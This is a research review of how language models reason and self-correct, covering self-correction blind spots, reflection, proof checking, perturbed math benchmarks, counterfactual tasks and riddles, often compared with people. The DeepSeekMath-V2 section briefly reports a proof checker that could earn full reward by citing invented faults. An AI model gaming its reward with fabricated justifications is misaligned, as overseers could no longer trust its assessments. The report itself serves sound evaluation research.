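The finding that models overlook errors in their own text but correct the same errors in someone else's comes from *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025). One example is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. When it stood in the user's message, the model corrected it. When the same words stood at the start of the model's own reply, the model ended the reply there. Tsui measured this difference on three sets of problems, from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, and defined the blind spot as

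1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text).

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average across 14 models, none of them reasoning models, was 64.5%. Since the user's errors and the model's were identical, a lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain the difference. Tsui attributes the difference to training data: phrases such as "wait" and "hold on" are rare in the texts that developers use to fine-tune ordinary models and very common in those for reasoning models. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

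Adding "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the self-correction blind spot by 89.3%. This shows that the models could often make the correction, but not that "Wait" is a good general remedy. The test added the word only after wrong text, so it gave the model a hint much like an oracle label.

The blind spot also explains only a small part of the errors that models make naturally. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

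### Revisions in natural answers

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often models correct themselves without intervention. They collected 3,427 answers to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another language model to mark every point where a chain of thought reached a possible final answer. They counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

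More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, whether right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

A good checker should confirm most answers when most of them are right, so a high rate of confirmation isn't in itself a failure. Kang and colleagues also stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as a detector recognised a first answer. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%. By that measure, reflection had removed about a fifth of the errors and used 30% of the tokens.

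The larger problem is that this method does not count corrections made before the first answer. If a model makes a mistake, corrects it and then gives the right answer, it is counted as right on the first try. In the study, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 and 4.6 points in two pairs of models, but added only 0.1 and 0.3 points to the benefit of reflection. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that their model learned to improve its first answer rather than revise it. But first answers could improve because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it corrects more of them along the way, and these figures can't distinguish between the two.

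d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the chain of thought. They trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights by reinforcement learning and collected more than a million answers to competition problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. GPT-4o judged whether the model had changed its approach partway through. It found such shifts in about 6% of answers, and they did not become more helpful as training went on.

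For the smallest model, answers with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and answers without one 16.44% of the time. This comparison is misleading because the model shifted most often on Rush Hour, where it almost never found a solution with or without a shift. On the mathematics problems alone, the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%. That difference partly reflects the difficulty of the problems, and it shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared answers to the same problem. Shifting may not have caused the remaining difference either, since a model may be more likely to change its approach when an attempt is already going badly.

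Prompting the model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model answer each problem a second time with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy across all MATH-500 answers rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, and the gain was larger where the model's token probabilities had shown high uncertainty. On crosswords the gain was only half a point.

The second pass turned 50,574 wrong mathematics answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. It changed about 23% of the answers that were initially wrong and about 23% of those that were initially right. Accuracy rose because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a second pass would stop helping once first-pass accuracy reached about 51%, a level that current models far exceed on this test. The second pass also requires extra computation.

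Newer and larger models also have trouble acting on the problems they find. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 11 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max, 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of letters stand for a word or phrase. Solvers often have to give up one reading of a clue for another, so these puzzles offer more occasions for revision than mathematics does. When models explicitly noted a conflict between their answer and a clue in their reasoning, they failed to reach a better interpretation in 32.7% to 66.9% of cases, depending on the model. Models sometimes found a better reading and then dropped it, as Doubao 2.1 Pro did with 653 of the 1,084 it found.

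Overall, revision still made every model's final answers more accurate than its first ones, by between 0.6 and 11.4 points. The comparisons between models are less reliable because the amount of visible reasoning differed so much. Kimi K3 showed about 19,000 characters per puzzle and GPT-5.5 only about 154, which suggests that much of GPT-5.5's reasoning was hidden from the researchers.

### Proofs that models check and rewrite

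The benefits of revision are clearer when a system uses a lot of computation for checking. Proofs are a good test of this because they often have no final number to compare with a known answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, looks for faults in them and rewrites them.

DeepSeek's proof-writing model at first tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. This resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured, but here the errors were the model's own. DeepSeek had trained the checker on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones. The checker could still get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but citing invented faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to judge whether the reported faults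 were real.

The checker was then used to train the writer, which had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. The proof's score determined 76% of the reward, and the quality of the assessment determined 24%. A fatally flawed proof received a reward of 0 if the writer rated it perfect and 0.24 if the writer described its faults accurately. A correct proof with an accurate assessment received 1. Reporting an error therefore increased the reward, but fixing it first increased the reward far more.

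In the final tests, a single model both wrote and checked the proofs, without outside proof-checking software. For each of the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the most promising proofs to address the faults it had found, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

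This is strong evidence that a model can learn to judge its reasoning as well as its final answers. It does not establish the claim that Huang and colleagues disputed, since they tested models that had no special training in checking and reviewed each answer once or twice. It is also unclear how much of the success came from rewriting proofs and how much from using thousands of checks to pick the best of many.

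Special training may not be essential, however. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a procedure in which an existing model alternately checks a proof and improves it. The procedure solved five of the six Olympiad problems with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. With another method of boosting performance, their reported scores were 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 came out before the competition, so they could not have seen the problems in training. Six problems make a small test, but such large gains with three different models are unlikely to be due to chance.

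## Reworded, renumbered and newly written test questions

New Olympiad problems appear only once a year, so researchers who want questions a model hasn't seen often alter old ones. If the altered question requires the same inference, a model that reasons should score as well as before, while a model that memorised the answers should do worse. The last problem in this table comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), an Apple study, and the others are simpler versions of it.

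| Change | Problem | Correct answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. How many kiwis does Oliver have? | 190 | none, if the model has memorised it |
| New names | Priya picks 44 plums on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. How many plums does Priya have? | 190 | none, if the model recalls the numbers |
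| New numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday, 47 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. How many kiwis does Oliver have? | 140 | 190, from memory |
| Irrelevant clause | As in the first version, but "five of them were a bit smaller than average" on Sunday | 190 | 185, from subtracting the small ones |

Changing only the names is a weak test, because a model that remembers the answer, 190, could still be right. Changing the numbers prevents this but can make the arithmetic harder. Adding the extra clause doesn't change the arithmetic, but the model may misread it. A lower score can therefore come from contamination, harder arithmetic, misreading or distraction, and only contamination would mean that the model had memorised the test. A steady score doesn't prove that the model reasons either, since it may have learned a procedure for this type of problem that works with any numbers.

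### New numbers in old problems

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each one 50 times. They gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. They also made a version with an irrelevant clause in every question.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause |
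|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the test questions made little difference, while changing the numbers made more. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to "replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

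The scores with new names and numbers give little support to the idea that models recall their answers. If Gemma 2 9B had relied only on recall, new numbers should have brought its score close to zero, but it fell only from 87% to 79%. Even if recall explains the whole fall, it would account for only about a tenth of the model's original right answers. GPT-4o's score hardly changed.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it important that scores differed between the 50 sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that chance alone would produce such differences. A model with a 79.1% chance of answering any question correctly would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 4.1 questions per set. Gemma's was 3.0. Mirzadeh and colleagues answered that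 someone who understands a question should get it right whatever names it contains, so scores should hardly vary. Gemma's standard deviation falls between these two predictions, so whether it answered correctly depended partly on the question and partly on details that shouldn't matter.

Another objection is that the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder. In the one template that the Apple paper prints in full, the original question has 62 toys, but the template allows only totals from 100 to 500, so it could never produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made mistakes in plain addition and estimated that it would get all three sums in this template right 82.1% of the time with Apple's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. The 4.5-point difference is not far from the model's overall fall of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template.

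Apple's researchers had checked for arithmetic errors by extracting the equations from Gemma 2 9B's solutions. They found that 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points, so arithmetic errors probably explain some of Gemma's eight-point fall, but not most of it.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed by a statistically significant amount in only 8 of the 20. The new questions contained larger numbers, and once the researchers accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. The other models may still have been affected, because a comparison with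 just 100 original questions can easily miss a fall of a few points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, can greatly understate the uncertainty on small test sets.

Długosz and colleagues also varied the prompts to find out why the eight models did worse. Phi-2 no longer did worse when it wrote a Python program and the computer did the calculation, which suggests that its arithmetic was poor. Gemma 2B no longer did worse when the worked examples listed the given quantities before solving the problem, so it may have had trouble tracking what each number referred to. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. These diagnoses are tentative because they are based on the models' answers, not their internal workings, but they suggest that a single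 verdict on "LLM reasoning" is premature.

### A newly written twin of GSM8K

Writing new questions avoids the problem of near-copies, but the new test has to be as hard as the old one. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems, without help from any language model. They matched it to GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When other people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old set and 4.36 from the new one, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

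The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new questions than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on the new questions, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. This is the result we would expect if contamination caused the other models' drops, because these two models could not have trained on the old questions.

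Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger falls in accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest falls assigned the text a fairly low probability, so leaked questions can't be the whole explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score.

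A model that has seen the test can still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new set but solved more than half of it, about as much as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score showed no sign of dropping, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of only that model's training data. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, whether or not it has seen the test.

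### Clauses that should not matter

In the Apple study, accuracy fell most when a question included an irrelevant clause. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were small, and both Llama 3 8B and o1-mini subtracted those five and answered 185 instead of 190. Most models did no better even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause.

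Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends on the clause. School problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so someone might suppose that the small kiwis shouldn't count. But no sensible reading leads to the answer that OpenAI's o1-preview gave to another problem, in which Liam buys school supplies and has to pay for them now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct total is $291. The model took 10% off and gave $261.90, last year's price.

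*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. With these clauses added, the models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses truly irrelevant, such as a discount for buying at least 50 anchors when the customer buys fewer. Among those it rejected was a remark that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which could well change the score. On the 117 problems with truly irrelevant clauses, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

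GPT-4o allows a direct comparison because it was also tested in the original study, where it lost 32 points. Since the model was the same, the difference must lie in the clauses, and many of Apple's may have been ambiguous too. However, a clause that GPT-5.5 recognises as irrelevant may be easy for language models in general to ignore, so the sorting could have removed the cases that would have exposed a failure. A second model sorted the same clauses and kept 36% of them instead of 12%. The falls were again indistinguishable from zero, so the result depends less on one judge, but people would be better judges of what a reasonable reader would ignore.

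### "None of the other answers"

In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) changed multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct option. A model can no longer succeed by linking the question to a familiar answer, and has to reject each of the others. They tested 16 models on MMLU and on a private set of Spanish university-entrance questions. Scores fell by 10% to 93% of each model's original score. An earlier version of the study, *None of the Others* (2025), gives the detailed results, including these for MMLU in English.

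| Model | Original options | "None of the other answers" correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B (reasoning model) | 72% | 60% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 89% | 65% |

GPT-3.5 did far worse than the 25% it would have got by guessing. Lack of knowledge can't explain that, so the model must have avoided the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues had expected this, because "none of the others" is common in real exams but seldom right. Avoiding it is a heuristic that fails here, but it also means that the scores depend on both how well a model can reject wrong answers and how readily it will choose an unusual option. For example, a model that always chose "None of the other answers" would score 100% without reading the questions.

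The changed question is also harder. Someone who vaguely remembers that the capital of Australia isn't Sydney may pick Canberra when it is listed, but feel much less sure about rejecting Sydney, Melbourne and Perth when it isn't. Because the changed question requires a different inference, even a good reasoner with patchy knowledge should do worse.

The private questions help separate these effects from contamination. Scores fell by an average of 57% on MMLU, which is public, and 50% on the private set. The difference is consistent with some memorisation of MMLU, but the fall was nearly as large on the private questions, which no model could have memorised. The reasoning models' scores fell least, and a model's size was a poor predictor of how much its score fell.

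### Alice's brothers and sisters

An average fall in accuracy can hide large differences between versions of one question. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle so short that almost nothing but its numbers could vary. Alice has a given number of brothers and a given number of sisters, and the models must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions with different numbers, none larger than seven, and put each to the models at least 30 times.

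GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Neither harder arithmetic nor chance can explain this difference over so many attempts. The researchers also asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer and needs the same addition, and the models did well on every version. The models could therefore count Alice among the girls, but didn't reliably do so when the question was about her brother. This is much better evidence of an unreliable method than a fall of a few points on GSM8K, because a model that had worked out "sisters plus one" should not fail with particular small numbers.

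Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, solved all four versions but did badly on a similar puzzle involving both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original puzzle had leaked into Claude's training data. To show that leakage could have this effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original puzzle, and it also learned to solve that puzzle but not the similar one. This result makes leakage a plausible explanation for Claude's performance but doesn't prove it.

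Reasoning models did better, but not consistently. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek R1 averaged 58.8%, and its scores varied widely between sets of numbers, although it scored 97.3% on the competition problems of MATH-500. A smaller model trained on its output, R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. A few puzzles with four to six sets of numbers can't establish how common such gaps are, but they show that a model can score high on harder problems and still fail easy ones.

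### Right every time

Current models seldom fail simple questions outright, so a single try reveals little about them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures consistency. The test, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has a new question and three variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the picture layout. A family was included only if at least three of four people solved the new question.

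Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score takes, for each question, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct, and multiplies these chances across the four questions in the family. If a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right, the draw for the question with the error leaves out the wrong answer only a third of the time, so that one error lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%.

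| Model | One try | Every time, across variants | Every time, mathematics and symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% |

The five best models averaged 85.8% on the strict score, compared with 97% on individual answers. If errors were independent, a model that got each answer right 97% of the time would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore be concentrated in a few question families, and in most families these models answered every version correctly.

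Rewording wasn't the main problem either. The 12 best models solved the original questions and their variants with similar consistency, differing by at most 4.5 points. When a model failed a family, it usually made errors on only one question, and often many models failed the same one. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Some variants were evidently harder for models in ways their writers hadn't foreseen, though the underlying task was the same.

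Perception errors, such as miscounting objects in a picture, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so the overall score is a weaker measure of reasoning than the scores on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, so that it reasoned less before answering, cut its strict score on the mathematical and symbolic tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual tasks fell by only 3.1 points.

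The failure rates also overstate how often models fail ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed. People answered the first questions of the final families correctly 90.8% of the time.

Across these studies, the drops in score have mostly become smaller. In 2024, several small models lost 6 to 12 points when the numbers changed, and GPT-4o lost 32 when irrelevant clauses were added. In the 2026 repeat, Claude Opus 4.6 lost no more than 2 points on the screened clauses, and by November the best models could solve nearly every family of simple mathematical and symbolic questions every time. Part of the improvement comes from better test questions, as GPT-4o's two results show, and results from different tests can't be combined into a single measure of progress. But the claim that changing names and numbers is enough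 to make a leading model fail no longer fits the evidence.

In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one. A heuristic would be expected to produce such errors, which appear when a change to a familiar question also changes its answer.

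## Familiar tasks under unusual rules, given to models and to people

Most of the altered questions so far kept the task's rules and changed its names, numbers or answer options. Another kind of test changes a rule that people normally take for granted and leaves the rest of the procedure alone, as in the earlier example of addition in base nine, where "27" means two nines and seven. Here is 27 + 35 in base ten and in base nine.

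| Step | Base ten | Base nine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 5 | Twelve is one ten and 2: write 2, carry 1 | Twelve is one nine and 3: write 3, carry 1 |
| 2 + 3 + the carried 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer | 62 | 63 |

Adding in base ten out of habit gives 62, but some sums don't reveal this mistake. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both bases. Researchers call problems with a changed rule counterfactual tasks, because the solver has to work out what follows if a usual assumption doesn't hold. A model whose method depends on the old rule should do much worse under the new one.

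### Base nine and moved chess pieces

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks of this kind for GPT-4 and three other models. They added easier questions to check whether the model had understood the new rule, since a wrong answer might only mean that it hadn't. In base nine, they asked which number follows a given one (30 follows 28). In chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops. They first asked where those pieces now stood, as the easier question, and then whether a four-move opening was legal. Moving a white knight to f3, for instance, is a common first move in ordinary chess but impossible from the new squares. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

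| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Check question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Work out what a Python program outputs | Lists numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Complete a group of cards in the game SET | New rule for the numbers on the cards | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
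| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess result is the clearest. GPT-4 located the pieces correctly every time, yet its judgements of the openings were hardly more accurate than chance (50%). Swapping the pieces doesn't complicate the rules of movement, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the result.

Familiarity with a rule seems to matter more than how close it is to the usual one. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base eight and 74.0% in base sixteen, both of which programmers use. It scored only 38.6% in base nine and 56.5% in base eleven, although these are closer to base ten.

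GPT-4 evidently had some ability to add in base nine but didn't use it reliably, so its errors don't show that it was only reciting. Its accuracy fell to 32.2% on three-digit sums and 14.6% on four-digit ones. This is roughly the decline expected from a column procedure that got 62% of columns right, which would score about 38%, 24% and 15% on sums of two, three and four digits. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit sums rose to 88.4%, which would be hard to explain if it had only base-ten answers to draw on. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the examples did not close the gap with base ten, but they also write that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They supposed that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but did not test any people.

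### Common and rare versions of one cipher

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace such failures to autoregressive training, in which a model learns to predict each word from the words before it. They argue that a model trained this way will do better on tasks that are common in its training text, and will tend to give probable answers even when a task has only one correct answer.

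One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The same procedure decodes all 25 possible shifts, but three are much more common in web text than the rest. A shift of one is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and people on online forums use a shift of thirteen to hide spoilers.

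GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three, and at least half with a shift of thirteen. It decoded fewer than 3% with any other shift, even though the prompt named the shift and included an example. If larger shifts were simply harder, GPT-4 should have done better with a shift of two than with a shift of three, but it decoded only 2% with a shift of two.

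In one case with a shift of eight, the hidden sentence was "But this time, there may also be another reason," and GPT-4 answered "Say what you, think and then be silent." Someone who miscounted a few letters would have produced a misspelt version of the right sentence, but GPT-4 produced different, mostly fluent English. Even with the familiar shift of thirteen, its accuracy was 51% when the hidden sentence was ordinary English and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

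A sorting test helps rule out the possibility that the rare versions are just harder. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which are mentioned about equally often, so reversing the order isn't a problem in itself.

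McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that they are impossible, and they mostly used plain prompts without written steps. The same group later tested the reasoning model o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On many of the tests, o1 did substantially better than earlier models. Training for reasoning had reduced its sensitivity to probability, but it was still sensitive in the same ways.

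### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Most people who are shown "a b c d" changing to "a b c e" will change "i j k l" to "i j k m". In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better overall on such puzzles than 57 students, and concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy. But the alphabet is a very familiar sequence, and Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data. They tested it with altered alphabets.

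Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this on a larger scale with both people and models. In one of their alphabets, b and u trade places. If the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one, "q r s t" should become "q r s b" instead of the usual "q r s u". On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones. On the most complicated puzzles, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%, and the alphabet didn't much affect either.

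They also used digit matrices, grids of numbers in which the solver must find the pattern and fill in the missing entry. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented these as a text version of a well-known visual intelligence test.

| Solver | Original puzzles | Symbols instead of digits | Gap moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 79.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 79.2% | 47.7% |

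The models beat people on the original puzzles and kept their lead when symbols replaced the digits, so they can't have relied on familiar number sequences. But their accuracy fell sharply when the gap was no longer always in the bottom right corner, although GPT-4 could correctly say where it was. This is possibly because models can fill a gap at the end by continuing the text, as they were trained to do, while a gap elsewhere requires them to use the same pattern in a less familiar way.

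Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had meanwhile replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar order. They gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the positions, and it then did about as well as people. GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

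The two versions of GPT-4 also differed in how much they wrote. The researchers told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote a long chain of thought, so some of the improvement may have come from the written steps rather than the ability to count. Lewis and Mitchell also found that their models could usually name the letter after a given one in a new alphabet, which is the only lookup that many of the simple puzzles require.

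Still, a list of positions doesn't reveal which relation to apply, so GPT-4 must have found the relation itself when it solved these puzzles. The reply by Webb and colleagues is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could draw the analogy, while the results of Lewis and Mitchell show that the model couldn't reliably apply it in a new alphabet without written steps or tools. These findings conflict only if reasoning by analogy requires both abilities.

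### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a basket holds six eggs and six people each take one, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg in it. If only five people take an egg, one is left over and there is no trick. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people. Each person got three original riddles and three altered ones.

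| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick that was no longer there. The wording is partly responsible, because a question such as "How is that possible?" suggests that something is puzzling. But people given the same wording looked for a trick in only 11.6% of the altered riddles, while the models did so in 49.7%. For the original riddles, the figures were 63.3% for people and 82.7% for the models.

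To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. We would expect this if the remembered answer interfered with solving the altered version.

Memory alone doesn't determine how well a model solves the altered riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Claude solved about a third of the altered versions and Gemini solved 86%. Gemini did better than people on both the original and altered riddles, and it looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered ones. The average of the nine models therefore doesn't show how well Gemini adapted to the changed questions.

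The study is also a poor guide to how reasoning models normally perform. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models ran in an extended reasoning mode, and the prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. This gave the models little opportunity to notice that a familiar riddle had changed. The study did not test whether more opportunity to reason would have helped Claude or GPT-5.4.

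### People make content errors too

If being misled by familiar content shows that a system doesn't reason, then people don't reason either. In the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers", the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which becomes obvious if "roses" is replaced with "dogs". Lampinen and colleagues gave people and language models problems with the same logical structure but with content that fitted ordinary beliefs, contradicted them or was nonsense. According to the science news service EurekAlert!, both people and models generally reasoned more accurately when the content was realistic or fitted their beliefs. GPT-4's lower score on premises that contradict common sense may therefore reflect a weakness that people share.

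People who can state a simple rule correctly don't always apply it consistently. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites earlier work by Lupyan in which people who knew how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for odd. Many who got it right still said it was "less even" than 400.

Studdiford and Lupyan compared 46 models with 142 people on 433 short problems about everyday events. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to say whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models tended to get this wrong. People averaged 71%, and they did worst on largely the same kinds of problem as Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized Google model (a correlation of 0.89).

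When people in a second group later saw again the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes and gave reasons for them, so the errors were not just lapses of attention.

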